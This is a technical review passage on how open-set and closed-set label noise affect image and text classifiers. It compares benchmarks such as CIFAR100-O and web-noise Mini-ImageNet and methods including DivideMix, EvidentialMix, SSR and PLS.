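The paper's definitions distinguish hard noise from easy noise only by their labels, so a leopard with a random label is easy noise even if it looks very much like a cat. The abstract instead describes hard noise as similar to the known classes and easy noise as dissimilar.

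Feng and colleagues prove a theorem that compares the error inflation (the test error that noise adds beyond the unavoidable minimum) of easy and hard noise for a single image, with no closed-set noise present. Easy noise inflates error no more than hard noise in the fitted case, and no less in the overfitted case.

### The theorem on a single ambiguous image

For example, an image might belong to known classes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and to two outside classes with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10. Hard noise might label images from the first outside class as class 2 and images from the second as class 1.

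| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Label probability, easy noise | 0.433 | 0.333 | 0.233 |
| Label probability, hard noise | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

In the fitted case, the network predicts the most probable label. Easy noise adds the same amount, 0.40/3, to every known class, so class 1 remains the most probable. The same holds for any other image, so easy noise alone never causes error inflation in the fitted case. Hard noise adds 0.30 to class 2 and only 0.10 to class 1. The network then predicts class 2, and the inflation is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 of the image's sampling probability.

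An overfitted network repeats whichever label it memorised. Only the cases in which the image shows a known class count in the test, and in those cases the three classes have probabilities of 0.500, 0.333 and 0.167. Multiplying the chance of each label by the chance that it is right gives the expected accuracy:

- easy noise: 0.433 × 0.500 + 0.333 × 0.333 + 0.233 × 0.167 = 0.367
- hard noise: 0.40 × 0.500 + 0.50 × 0.333 + 0.10 × 0.167 = 0.383

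Hard noise gives slightly higher expected accuracy than easy noise here because it assigned the outside classes to classes 1 and 2, which are the more likely answers for this image. If it had assigned both to class 3, the expected accuracy would have been 0.300, well below that of easy noise.

More generally, the algebra implies that hard noise is the milder kind in the overfitted case if a weighted average of known-class probabilities is at least 1/A, where A is the number of known classes. The average covers the classes that receive outside images, and each class is weighted by the outside probability it receives. In the example, the average is 0.375, just above the threshold of one third. If both outside classes were sent to class 3, it would be 0.167.

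This depends on the verbal definition of hard noise, which gives each outside class the label of the most similar known class. The matrix only requires each outside class to have a single label. Even with the most similar class as the label, an individual image may be an exception. For example, a blurred photograph might show a leopard or a dog, but almost certainly not a cat. Labelling all leopards "cat" would then be worse for this image than labelling them at random. Such images are probably uncommon, because pictures that might show a leopard usually look more like cats than like dogs.

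The fitted half of the theorem doesn't need this condition, but it does assume there is no closed-set noise. If closed-set errors have already made a wrong class the most common label, easy noise leaves it the most common, while hard noise might by chance restore the correct class.

### Accuracy with easy and hard noise

The theorem is about ambiguous images. A clear photograph of a leopard causes almost no error inflation whatever its label, so open-set and closed-set noise should differ very little on a dataset of mostly clear photographs.

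They differed considerably when Feng and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR100-O, and the gap widened as the noise rate rose. These are the test accuracies with ordinary cross-entropy:

| Noise rate | Easy noise (%) | Hard noise (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.6 | 87.2 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 80.4 | 84.7 | 4.3 |
| 30% | 77.0 | 84.2 | 7.2 |
| 40% | 71.4 | 82.9 | 11.5 |

The team also tried two loss functions designed to tolerate wrong labels, generalised cross-entropy and symmetric cross-entropy. At 40% noise, generalised cross-entropy scored 70.8% with easy noise and 80.0% with hard noise, while symmetric cross-entropy scored 72.9% and 81.4%. Hard noise did less harm than easy noise at every noise rate with all three losses, so the direction of the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

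A more likely reason for the gap is that a network can fit hard noise with a general rule. Treating leopards as cats fits every leopard in the training set. Easy noise follows no such rule, so the best a network can do without memorising is to give every known class the same probability, as with the random labels in ODNL. To reduce the loss further, it has to distinguish each leopard from leopards with different labels. It may have to draw some of these distinctions in the part of the feature space where it also represents cats.

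This would also fit the finding in *Unlocking the Power of Open Set* that accuracy rose when outside images were added to the class the network already predicted for them. Hard noise could make class sizes uneven, though, and the accuracy figures may include the effect of this. If there are more outside classes than known ones, hard noise can assign several of them to the same known class and none to another, so "cat" might end up with far more training images than "aeroplane".

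In the frozen set-up, which approximates the fitted case, easy and hard noise behaved differently from how they did in training from scratch. Feng and colleagues report that this agrees with their theorem, which would make easy noise milder there, but they show the result only as curves. Scattered labels are therefore worse for a network that trains until it has memorised them, while concentrated labels are worse for one that cannot memorise.

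Most earlier experiments trained large networks from scratch and used scattered labels, the more damaging kind of labelling for such training. The 2019 and 2021 studies still found open-set noise much milder than symmetric noise.

### Concentrated labels in closed-set noise

Concentrating the labels has the opposite effect on closed-set noise. In the 2019 study by Lee and colleagues, 40% noise lowered the network's accuracy by about 16 points more when each class had a single wrong label than when the noise was symmetric. Closed-set errors remove images from their correct class, and concentrated errors put all of those images in one other class. Labelling leopards "cat" when the dataset has no leopard class doesn't remove any images from "cat", and the leopards have no correct label for "cat" to compete with.

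Recent results on structured closed-set noise show that such effects can be large. In *Conveyance*, Taha, Montavon and Körber (2026) trained networks with ordinary cross-entropy on several patterns of label error, including column noise, where every wrong label is "cat" or "dog", and block noise, which confines errors to groups of classes.

| Dataset and noise | Nominal rate | Test accuracy (%) |
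|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0% | 91.67 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric | 45% | 80.53 |
| CIFAR-10, column | 60% | 54.70 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 0% | 70.14 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric | 45% | 41.03 |
| CIFAR-100, block | 60% | 56.87 |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy was almost 16 points higher with 60% block noise than with 45% asymmetric noise. The CIFAR-10 figure also makes asymmetric noise look milder than it should, because only four confusions between classes were possible. If the 45% rate applies to four of the ten classes, about 18% of all labels were wrong.

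Whether open-set noise is worse than closed-set noise can therefore depend on the pattern of labels in each. The fairest comparisons are probably easy open-set noise with symmetric noise, and hard open-set noise with asymmetric noise. Results from training from scratch suggest that open-set noise should compare more favourably in the second pairing, because concentrating the labels makes closed-set noise more harmful and open-set noise less so.

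Taha and colleagues also propose a loss function that takes a list of plausible confusions without their probabilities. Under asymmetric noise, it raised accuracy to 89.68% on CIFAR-10 and to 70.43% on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was about the same as with clean labels. The method assumes that every image belongs to a class on the list, so it has no entry for an image from outside those classes, such as a leopard.

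### Resemblance without matching labels

Easy and hard noise use the same images with different labels. Wei and colleagues instead changed the images and kept the labels random. They blended known-class images into the outside ones, and accuracy was higher without the blending. Resemblance to a known class thus seems to help when the label matches that class, as with a leopard labelled "cat", and to hurt when the label is arbitrary, as with a leopard labelled "aeroplane".

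*Friends and Foes in Learning from Noisy Labels* (2021) similarly argues that categories close to a known class in appearance or meaning can either help or confuse a learning algorithm, depending on how it handles the noisy images. The paper criticises the usual noisy versions of CIFAR because they contain only closed-set noise, spread symmetric errors without regard to similarity and keep the classes the same size. Its own datasets add images from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and from Tiny ImageNet to CIFAR-100, with separate rates for open-set and closed-set noise.

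The house numbers that Wang and colleagues used look unlike anything in CIFAR-10 but did more damage than their other outside collections, so resemblance does not fully explain the damage.

Many benchmarks do not control how closely the outside classes resemble the known ones. CIFAR80N-O, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, uses the last 20 classes of CIFAR-100 as its outside classes. The classes are in alphabetical order, so tigers, wolves and willow trees are outside, along with telephones and wardrobes, while leopards, foxes and oak trees are known. Little can be learned about either near or distant outside classes from an average over this mixture.

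Newer work tries to make the noise depend on the image. Garg (2025) studies closed-set and open-set noise of this kind together and introduces a benchmark for it. His example of closed-set noise is a bird labelled "airplane", and his example of open-set noise is a helicopter with the same label. Mislabelling the helicopter is arguably the more reasonable mistake, even though "bird" is one of the available labels and "helicopter" is not.

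### Wrong labels from the web

Jiang and colleagues made the largest comparison between artificial and natural errors. Datasets such as WebVision contain natural errors, but nobody knows exactly which labels are wrong, so an experimenter cannot vary the noise rate. Jiang and colleagues therefore collected images with wrong web labels and added them to clean datasets in controlled amounts.

They used Mini-ImageNet, a set of small pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, and Stanford Cars, which covers 196 models of car. The construction had four steps:

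1. Search Google for images, using either a class name or a training picture as the query. Searches by name supplied 82% of the images in the final benchmark.
2. Remove near-duplicates of the test images.
3. Ask three to five people whether each label is correct, and go with the majority. The annotators disagreed on 11% of the images.
4. Replace a chosen share of the clean images in every class with wrongly labelled web images, keeping the label.

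The team ended up with 54,400 wrongly labelled images for Mini-ImageNet and 12,629 for Stanford Cars. They built training sets at ten noise levels (0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 80%) and made matching sets with symmetric noise. They trained Inception-ResNet-v2, a large image network, either from scratch or by fine-tuning a version already trained on ImageNet.

The table gives peak accuracy with ordinary training, averaged over the ten levels:

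| Dataset and training | Symmetric noise (%) | Web noise (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 58.3 | 64.9 | +6.6 |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 53.8 | 77.7 | +23.9 |
| Mini-ImageNet, fine-tuned | 82.3 | 81.6 | −0.7 |
| Stanford Cars, fine-tuned | 70.0 | 82.4 | +12.4 |

Web noise did less damage than symmetric noise in three of the four cases and about the same in the fourth, even though the design favoured symmetric noise in two ways. Web images replaced clean ones, whereas symmetric noise kept all the original images and changed only their labels. The symmetric version of Mini-ImageNet also had 60,000 images to the web version's 50,000, because the team could not find enough wrong web images for classes such as "hotdog".

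The averages include the clean training sets, so the gap at high noise rates must be larger than the gap between the averages in the table. The spread across noise levels is further evidence of this. For Stanford Cars trained from scratch, the 95% interval over the ten levels was ±24.4 points with symmetric noise and ±10.4 with web noise, so accuracy depended much less on the amount of web noise than on the amount of symmetric noise.

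Mini-ImageNet's classes come from ImageNet, so the fine-tuned network had already learned them from correct labels and had little left to learn from the noisy data. This explains the tie. Pretraining on ImageNet does not train a network to distinguish 196 car models, and the gap on that task stayed above 12 points.

### Why web noise is not a test of open-set noise

It would be tempting to read these results as further evidence that open-set noise is milder. According to Albert and colleagues, images from outside the known classes are the dominant kind of wrong result in web searches. But Jiang and colleagues list three differences between their web noise and symmetric noise, and all three change at once:

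- *Resemblance.* A wrong web image tends to look like the class it is labelled as, or to be related to it in meaning.
- *Dependence on the image.* Some pictures are easier to mislabel than others. A Honda Civic photographed from the side looks much like a Honda Accord, but this confusion is rare from the front.
- *Vocabulary.* Web images can show anything. The wrong results for "ladybug" include flies and other insects that belong to no class in Mini-ImageNet.

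Only the last of these makes noise open-set. The annotators also judged only whether a label was right, so the benchmark does not separate open-set errors from closed-set ones. A wrong result for one car model may well show another model on the list, which would be a closed-set error. Web noise showed its largest advantage on the car dataset, where much of the noise could be closed-set, and this suggests that resemblance matters a good deal.

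Jiang and colleagues also favour resemblance, but as a hypothesis. Shuffling the labels among the wrong web images would test it, since this would keep their wide vocabulary but remove their resemblance to the labelled class. The comparison of easy and hard noise on CIFAR100-O comes close to this test. At 40% noise, giving the same kind of outside images labels that matched their appearance improved results by 11.5 points. Even easy noise was milder than closed-set noise in those experiments, so resemblance and open-set status probably both contribute to the web result, though how much each contributes is unknown.

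Web noise is also less uniform than the ladybug example implies. Albert and colleagues describe outside images from web searches as unrelated in meaning to any class in the dataset. That description would fit a cartoon character among the results for "jasmine" but not a fly among the ladybugs. Real web data probably contain a mix of noise resembling the hard and easy kinds, in proportions that depend on the search term.

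### The smaller fall after the peak

In these experiments, accuracy with symmetric noise peaked and then fell, and it fell further at higher noise levels. The fall was considerably smaller with web noise, and close to zero on Stanford Cars. The table above reports peak accuracy, so web noise would have an even larger advantage at the end of training.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that networks may not learn general patterns first when the noise comes from the web. If so, a small fall in accuracy means the network never found a good pattern that memorisation could damage. Web images come from an unlimited number of classes and are more complicated, which could make the patterns harder to find.

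The peak accuracy makes this reading doubtful. Training from scratch reached a higher average peak with web noise than with symmetric noise on both datasets, so the network had evidently learned something useful. It may have memorised the wrong web labels later, with little harm. In the theoretical model of Han and colleagues, overfitting begins when the noise in the mislabelled examples influences training more than the signal does. A fly labelled "ladybug" shares some of the signal with real ladybugs, so fitting its label need not change much of what the network has learned. The accuracy curves alone aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

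Early stopping and methods designed for noisy labels both help less with web noise than with symmetric noise. One such method, MentorMix by Jiang and colleagues, gives more weight to examples with a low loss and trains on blends of pairs of images. For networks trained from scratch on Mini-ImageNet, it raised average peak accuracy from 58.3% to 70.9% with symmetric noise, but only from 64.9% to 67.0% with web noise. Web noise therefore did less harm than symmetric noise under ordinary training but more under MentorMix, so a ranking of the two from one training method may not hold for another.

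### Evidence from text

A similar pattern appears in language data. *NoisywikiHow* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset built from instructions on the website wikiHow. The model receives one step of an article, such as "Talk about food differently", and has to choose the article's category, in this case "Losing Weight", from 158 options. The training set has 73,343 examples.

To add noise, the team replaced an example's text and kept its label, just as Jiang and colleagues did with images. The new text was the most similar step from another category, measured by the angle between numerical representations of the two texts. The team first replaced the examples with the closest matches, which it counted as the hardest. For example, "Rinse off the paste using warm water", from an article on making skin look lighter, could end up under "Coloring Hair".

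Most of the new texts probably came from categories outside the 158. The team drew them from material that had passed the quality filters but was missing from the final dataset, and the last filters had removed whole categories. If most of the texts did come from outside categories, the noise is close to hard open-set noise, with each outside text carrying the label of the category it most resembles.

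Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a pretrained language model, on this noise and on symmetric noise at the same rates. Over 20 passes through the data, test accuracy varied much less with the similar replacements than with symmetric noise, especially at 40% and 60% noise. They conclude that the model generalises much better under what they call real-world noise.

The absolute drops in score were small for such high noise rates. BART scored 61.72% on clean data, 54.57% with 40% of the texts replaced and 49.75% with 60% replaced. Six other pretrained language models lost about 10 to 12 points at 60%. Two of the seven scored slightly higher with 10% noise than with none, though differences of about a point may be chance.

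The name "real-world noise" is too strong, because an algorithm chose the replacements, not human annotators. As in the comparison with web images, resemblance, dependence on the example and vocabulary all change together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The comparison does show that the pattern is not limited to images or to networks trained from scratch.

The effect of label noise also depends on which classes it falls on. At a noise rate of 10%, BART scored 60.14% when the noise was confined to categories that are easy to confuse with a sibling, and 57.99% when it was confined to rare categories. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare categories having too few correct examples left. A uniform noise rate doesn't reflect this, because losing 10 of 100 examples does more harm than losing 100 of 1,000, although both are 10%.

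### What pretrained encoders change

Fine-tuning a pretrained network reduces the damage from both symmetric and web noise, and networks with higher ImageNet accuracy seem to reduce it more. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned seven networks on web noise, the results correlated with the networks' ImageNet accuracy (0.91 on Mini-ImageNet and 0.88 on Stanford Cars). They found no such correlation when they trained the same networks from scratch, so the advantage came from the pretrained features, not the network design.

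Good features do not make all outside images easy to find, however. A common way to look for them is by the *entropy* of the network's output, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the classes. The idea is that a network will be undecided about an image that fits no class. Feng and colleagues show that this works in principle for easy noise and may fail for hard noise. In the example with three known classes, the entropy in the fitted case is

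- 1.01 if the outside probability is shared among the known classes in proportion to their own, which is how the paper defines a clean sample
- 1.07 with easy noise
- 0.94 with hard noise.

Hard noise can make the network's output less evenly spread across the classes than it is for a clean sample, so the network appears more confident about the mislabelled image than about a clean one. Easy noise never has this effect.

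The results on ImageNet-O are consistent with this. After 20 passes through data with 40% open-set noise, entropy separated outside images from clean ones better when the noise was easy. Starting from a pretrained encoder (the part of a network that turns images into features) did not help much with hard noise, whether the encoder had been trained on images without labels or was CLIP's image encoder.

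CLIP, used without any training on the noisy data, separated outside images from clean ones more reliably than entropy did, for both easy and hard noise. The team compared each picture with a written description of its labelled class and with descriptions of other classes, which can include classes outside the dataset. If the picture matched one of the others better, they treated it as suspect. This also avoids a problem that hard noise creates for networks trained on the noisy data. If every leopard in that data is labelled "cat", the network can learn to predict "cat" for leopards with confidence.

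The method needs a model that can already recognise the outside classes. It is reasonable to assume that such a model exists for leopards, but less so for specialised images. *Unleashing the potential of open-set noisy samples against label noise* concerns medical images, where different classes look so alike that open-set errors are particularly hard to identify.

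## What happens when the training method corrects labels

Most of the comparisons so far used ordinary training, in which the network learns to fit the labels as given. A *relabelling method* replaces suspect labels with the network's own predictions, which can repair closed-set errors but not open-set ones. With such a method, closed-set noise can therefore do less harm than open-set noise, even though it does great damage in ordinary training.

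### How DivideMix relabels an image

DivideMix, a widely used relabelling method from 2020, trains two networks side by side. After a short warm-up on all the labels, it repeats four steps in every pass through the data:

1. Calculate the loss of every training image and fit two bell curves to the losses. Images that probably belong to the low-loss curve count as clean, and the rest count as noisy.
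2. Discard the labels of the noisy images, but keep the images.
3. Give each of these images a new label. To do this, average the predictions for several randomly altered copies of the image, then *sharpen* the average, which makes the most probable class more probable still.
4. Train on both groups together, using blends of pairs of images and their labels.

Each network sorts the images for the other, so that neither simply keeps confirming its own mistakes.

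With the usual setting, sharpening squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the network makes these predictions for a cat labelled "dog" and for a leopard:

| Image | Stage | Cat | Dog | Aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled cat | prediction | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Mislabelled cat | new label | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Leopard | prediction | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
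| Leopard | new label | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The network can recognise the mislabelled cat because it has already learned what cats look like from the correctly labelled ones, so the cat's new label is almost entirely right. For the leopard, the network predicted "cat" with low confidence, but sharpening raises the probability of "cat" in the new label, and the next training step moves the network's prediction towards that label. If the network learned the new label exactly, the next round would raise "cat" to 0.87. The method thus makes the network confident about an image for which low confidence was appropriate.

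### A reversal on CIFAR-10

Sachdeva, Cordeiro and colleagues (2020), in *EvidentialMix*, kept the total noise rate fixed and varied how much of the noise was closed-set. They replaced some CIFAR-10 images with randomly labelled outside images and added symmetric noise to some of the remaining images. They compared several methods, including DivideMix and Lee and colleagues' RoG. RoG trains a network in the ordinary way and then builds a new classifier on the features from several of its layers, so it does nothing to stop the network from memorising wrong labels.

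The table gives final accuracy at 60% total noise, with outside images from either ImageNet32 or CIFAR-100:

| Closed-set share of the noise | RoG, ImageNet32 | DivideMix, ImageNet32 | RoG, CIFAR-100 | DivideMix, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.9 | 92.5 | 82.1 | 88.7 |
| 25% | 78.1 | 92.2 | 72.9 | 89.8 |
| 50% | 70.3 | 92.8 | 66.3 | 91.5 |
| 75% | 64.7 | 93.2 | 62.0 | 93.0 |
| 100% | 59.8 | 94.6 | 59.5 | 94.3 |

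As closed-set errors replaced outside images at the same overall noise rate, RoG lost 26 points when the outside images came from ImageNet32 and 23 when they came from CIFAR-100. DivideMix gained two points and almost six, respectively. Closed-set noise was therefore more harmful than open-set noise for RoG, but less harmful for DivideMix. At 30% noise, RoG also lost points and DivideMix also gained them.

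Late memorisation explains most of RoG's fall. Its peak accuracy with ImageNet32 dropped only from 87.8% to 82.9%, while DivideMix's peak rose from 92.5% to 94.7%. The reversal still appears at peak accuracy, but it is much smaller.

Sachdeva and colleagues also tested the method of Wang and colleagues, which reduces the influence of suspect images without correcting their labels. Its final accuracy with ImageNet32 fell from 85.5% to 46.5% as the noise became closed-set. The size of this fall is doubtful because the original code was not public and Sachdeva and colleagues had to write their own version. Wang and colleagues had reported 78.15% accuracy under 40% closed-set noise.

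### Lost data or harmful images?

In this experiment, open-set noise replaces images of known classes with outside images. At 60% noise, 20,000 images keep their correct labels in every row of the table. With closed-set noise, the other 30,000 images also show known classes, and DivideMix can use most of them by correcting their labels. With open-set noise, those 30,000 images are missing, so the results do not establish that outside images harm DivideMix more than mislabelled images of known classes do.

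Missing data could account for the whole gap with ImageNet32, where DivideMix scored 2.1 points lower with open-set noise than with closed-set noise. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, removing 60% of CIFAR-10 seems to have lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by about four points, which is more than that gap. But the four-point estimate comes from a different training method and a paper with inconsistencies, so it can't confirm this explanation.

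Comparing the two sources gives a better indication of harm. DivideMix scored 3.8 points lower when the outside images came from CIFAR-100 than when they came from ImageNet, although the number of clean images was the same. Either the CIFAR-100 images did harm or the ImageNet images helped. The ImageNet images may well have helped, since Sachdeva and colleagues describe drawing them at random and mention no screening. ImageNet contains many dogs and birds, which DivideMix could have correctly labelled as CIFAR-10 classes.

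The closed-set noise may also have been slightly weaker than its nominal rate, if the random labels could include the true one. This would help every method a little in the lower rows, so it can't explain why RoG and DivideMix moved in opposite directions.

### Sorting images into three groups

DivideMix sorts images into only two groups, and Sachdeva and colleagues found that open-set and closed-set images had "basically indistinguishable" losses under this method. Their method, EvidentialMix, adds a second network with a different loss, designed to distinguish open-set from closed-set images.

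The second network produces an amount of evidence for each class, which can be zero but not negative. Let α_c be the evidence for class c plus one, and let S be the sum of these values over all classes. The estimated probability of class c is α_c/S, so a network with no evidence gives every class the same probability. The loss for one image is

Σ_c [ (y_c − α_c/S)² + α_c(S − α_c) / (S²(S + 1)) ]

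where y_c is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for the others. The first part measures how far the probabilities are from the label, and the second adds a penalty for uncertainty.

With ten classes, and 90 units of evidence whenever the network is confident, the loss takes three very different values:

| Image | Evidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 units for the class on the label | 0.01 |
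| Outside | none | 0.98 |
| Mislabelled known class | 90 units for another class | 1.81 |

An open-set image gets a mid-range loss because the network neither predicts its label nor confidently predicts another class. EvidentialMix fits 20 bell curves to the losses. It treats images as clean if their curve has a mean of at most 0.3, as closed-set noise if the mean is at least 0.7, and as open-set noise if it is in between. These thresholds seem to assume losses rescaled to between 0 and 1.

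The main network then trains on the clean and closed-set groups with DivideMix's procedure and skips the suspected outside images for that pass. Its predictions supply corrected labels for the second network, which should sort the images better in the next pass.

EvidentialMix had the highest accuracy in 17 of the 20 settings tested. When all the noise came from CIFAR-100 images, it finished at 91.9% with 30% noise, compared with 88.7% for DivideMix. At 60% noise its lead shrank to 0.7 points, and with ImageNet32 it finished 1.6 points behind. Skipping outside images is therefore not always better than relabelling them, at least when some may resemble known classes closely enough to be useful.

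Like DivideMix, EvidentialMix did better with closed-set noise. At a 60% noise rate, its final accuracy was about 94% when all the noise was closed-set, and 89.4% or 90.9%, depending on the source of the outside images, when all of it was open-set. The open-set results are close to the 90.98% that *Forget or Fine-tune?* reports for a ResNet-18 trained on what should be a similar number of clean images. If the results are comparable, EvidentialMix removed nearly all the harm from outside images, and the remaining loss of accuracy came from having less clean data.

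### A transition matrix with a row for outside images

Other methods correct for noise by leaving the labels unchanged and modelling the labelling errors. Given the transition matrix, a method can calculate the probabilities of the true classes from those of the noisy labels. For example, annotators might label 80% of cats correctly and call the rest dogs. An image with an 80% chance of the label "cat" and a 20% chance of "dog" would then be a cat.

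But if leopards receive the same labels as cats in the same proportions, this calculation classifies every leopard as a cat. *Instance Correction for Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (2021) identifies this as a general fault of such corrections.

The shared row for outside classes in *Extended T* is meant to prevent this. The paper treats everything outside the c known classes as a single "meta class". Nobody tells the method which images come from outside, so it has to estimate the rows from the noisy data:

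1. Train a network on the noisy labels and extract the features of each image.
2. Group the images into c + 1 clusters by their features.
3. Treat the c largest clusters as the known classes, and name each one after its most common label. Treat the remaining cluster as the meta class.
4. Find *anchor points*, which are images that almost certainly belong to one class. For the meta class, these are the images nearest the centre of its cluster.
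5. Take the network's label probabilities for the anchor points of each class as that class's row.

The last step works because an anchor point belongs to its class with a probability of nearly 1, so its chance of receiving each label is the entry for that label in the class's row of the matrix. The method also estimates a separate matrix for each group of similar images, to allow for label errors that depend on the image. The paper reports that the method is more robust than earlier ones to both artificial and real noise.

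Step 3 assumes that outside images are a small minority and look enough alike to form one cluster. CIFAR80N-O breaks both assumptions. Its outside classes, which range from tigers to telephones, are unlikely to share a cluster, and their images together outnumber those of any known class by 20 to one. Web data can have the same problem.

Even a perfectly estimated matrix isn't always enough to distinguish an outside image from a known one by its labels, because there are c + 1 unknown class probabilities and only c label probabilities to recover them from. In the example above, the rows for "cat" and the meta class would be identical, so the network would have to separate cats from leopards by appearance alone.

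### Seven training methods on CIFAR100-O

Feng and colleagues tested several training methods on CIFAR100-O with only open-set noise. These tests don't allow a comparison of the two kinds of noise, but they show how well each method handles outside images. As before, easy noise spreads the labels of outside images evenly across the known classes, and hard noise gives each outside class the label of the known class it most resembles.

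| Method | 20% easy | 40% easy | 20% hard | 40% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 80.4 | 71.4 | 84.7 | 82.9 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 81.0 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 82.2 | 72.9 | 85.4 | 81.4 |
| DivideMix | 78.3 | 75.4 | 73.8 | 67.5 |
| EvidentialMix | 88.4 | 82.7 | 89.8 | 87.2 |
| DSOS | 84.6 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 83.2 |
| SSR | 88.9 | 87.5 | 89.5 | 87.1 |

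DivideMix, a method designed for noisy labels, beat ordinary training by four points at 40% easy noise but scored more than 15 points lower than ordinary training at 40% hard noise.

The paper presents the losses (the first three rows) separately from the other methods. Both groups were tested on the same dataset, noise types and noise rates, but it is unclear from the main text whether they also share the same networks, training lengths and accuracy measure (peak or final). Small differences between the groups are therefore weak evidence. A 15-point gap is stronger evidence, although DivideMix might have scored lower than ordinary training on this dataset even without noise.

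Comparing changes within a row avoids most of this problem. When easy noise doubled from 20% to 40%, ordinary training lost nine points and DivideMix lost only three. When hard noise doubled, ordinary training lost about two points and DivideMix lost more than six. DivideMix therefore seems to resist easy noise better than ordinary training does, but hard noise worse.

Feng and colleagues do not explain this. The reason may be a part of DivideMix's loss that encourages the network to predict all classes equally often on average. Hard noise can assign several outside classes to "cat" and none to "aeroplane", so that far more images look like cats than aeroplanes. The network could then even out its predictions only by putting some images in the wrong classes. This is a guess, and poorly chosen settings might also explain the unusually low scores.

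The two alternative losses barely helped, and Feng and colleagues note that the theory behind them does not allow for outside images.

SSR, which Feng, Tzimiropoulos and Patras (2022) introduced, gave the most consistent results, with accuracy between 87.1% and 89.5% in all four tests. It assesses images by their neighbours in feature space and limits the damage from outside images by not relabelling them. All three researchers are among the five people who wrote this comparison, so they may have known more about tuning SSR than about tuning its competitors.

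DSOS, from the 2021 paper by Albert and colleagues on web data, uses a loss meant to separate clean, closed-set and open-set images into three groups, as EvidentialMix does. It was never more than about five points better than ordinary training, and with hard noise the difference was less than a point. Having a mechanism for open-set images therefore did not guarantee a higher score than SSR, which has no mechanism for detecting them.

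### Why uncertainty reveals easy noise but not hard noise

Feng and colleagues' example in which the entropy of the network's predictions can reveal easy noise but not hard noise reflects a general rule.

Let s be the probability that an image belongs to any known class, and let q be its probabilities for the individual known classes, rescaled to add up to one. After the warm-up, the network has roughly learned the label probabilities. Those are

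- q if the sample is clean
- s · q + (1 − s) · u with easy noise, where u gives every known class the same probability
- s · q + (1 − s) · h with hard noise, where h gives the labels of the outside classes that the image might show.

Mixing any set of probabilities with u makes it more even, so easy noise cannot lower the entropy. Mixing with h can raise or lower the entropy, because h may put all the probability on one class.

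For a clear photograph of a leopard, s is close to 0. With easy noise, the network gives each known class about the same probability, so the entropy is near its maximum. With hard noise, it predicts "cat" with near certainty, as it does for a real cat. EvidentialMix would then also have trouble, because its second network would assign strong evidence to "cat" and the leopard's loss would be low instead of in the middle.

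Yet EvidentialMix scored higher with 40% hard noise (87.2%) than with 40% easy noise (82.7%). Failing to detect leopards labelled "cat" may not matter much for accuracy on the known classes, since ordinary training was also fairly accurate despite them. If so, EvidentialMix's lead of almost 20 points over DivideMix on hard noise probably comes partly from differences other than detection, such as how much weight each method gives to its predicted labels.

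The CLIP test, which Feng and colleagues found more reliable than entropy, can also flag a cat mislabelled as a dog, because the image matches the description of a cat better than the description of a dog. To decide whether to relabel an image or leave it out, a method would also have to check whether the best match is a known class.

### More accurate detection can lower accuracy

Detecting noisy labels more accurately does not always produce a better classifier. In *An accurate detection is not all you need to combat label noise*, Albert, Valmadre and colleagues (2024) built a detector that outperformed existing ones on standard measures, but training on the images it kept gave worse results.

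The detector uses *contrastive learning* without labels, which trains the network to give altered copies of the same image similar features and different images dissimilar ones. Outside images resemble few others in the training set, so training tends to move their features to one side, where a flat boundary can separate them. This worked less well with web images than with artificial mixtures, because wrong search results usually have something in common with the class. Taking features from earlier layers of the network improved the separation.

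The team placed the boundary without human help by using the output of an existing method, either PLS or RRL, as imperfect training labels for it. PLS flags images with a high loss, and RRL flags images whose neighbours have different labels. The team then deleted the suspect images and trained a network on the rest with ordinary cross-entropy. They used Jiang and colleagues' web-noise version of Mini-ImageNet at reduced resolution.

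| Images used for training | Accuracy at 20% noise | Accuracy at 80% noise |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56.9 | 38.5 |
| Those kept by PLS | 59.5 | 45.1 |
| Those kept by the new detector, based on PLS | 58.6 | 41.3 |
| Those kept by RRL | 58.9 | 43.1 |
| Those kept by the new detector, based on RRL | 58.0 | 41.7 |
| All correctly labelled images and no others | 60.2 | 46.2 |

The new detector lowered accuracy in all four comparisons with the method it was based on. Albert and colleagues found that most of the clean images it wrongly rejected showed a single object on a plain black or white background. Contrastive learning had grouped these images by background instead of by object. They are among the clearest examples of their class, so losing a few of them can reduce accuracy more than keeping some wrongly labelled images.

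Wang and colleagues attributed the poor results of deletion to the loss of clean images near class boundaries. Here, the valuable images were the simplest ones. Counting correct detections would not reveal the problem in either case, because it weights every image equally.

The first and last rows also provide the control that the CIFAR-10 replacement studies lacked. Wrong web images lowered the accuracy of ordinary training by 3.3 points at 20% noise and 7.7 points at 80%, in addition to the loss from having fewer correct images. These figures combine open-set and closed-set errors.

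In the full PLS method, which also relabels images, the new detector raised accuracy at 20% and 40% noise but lowered it at 60% and 80%. Alternating between the two detectors from one pass to the next gave better results, since they tended to miss different images. At 80% noise, alternating reached 49.73% accuracy, compared with 48.71% for PLS alone and 50.19% for perfect detection.

Unlike DivideMix, PLS also estimates how reliable its predicted label for a suspect image is, and gives little weight to unreliable predictions. A leopard image whose new label had a low reliability estimate would then have little influence on training.

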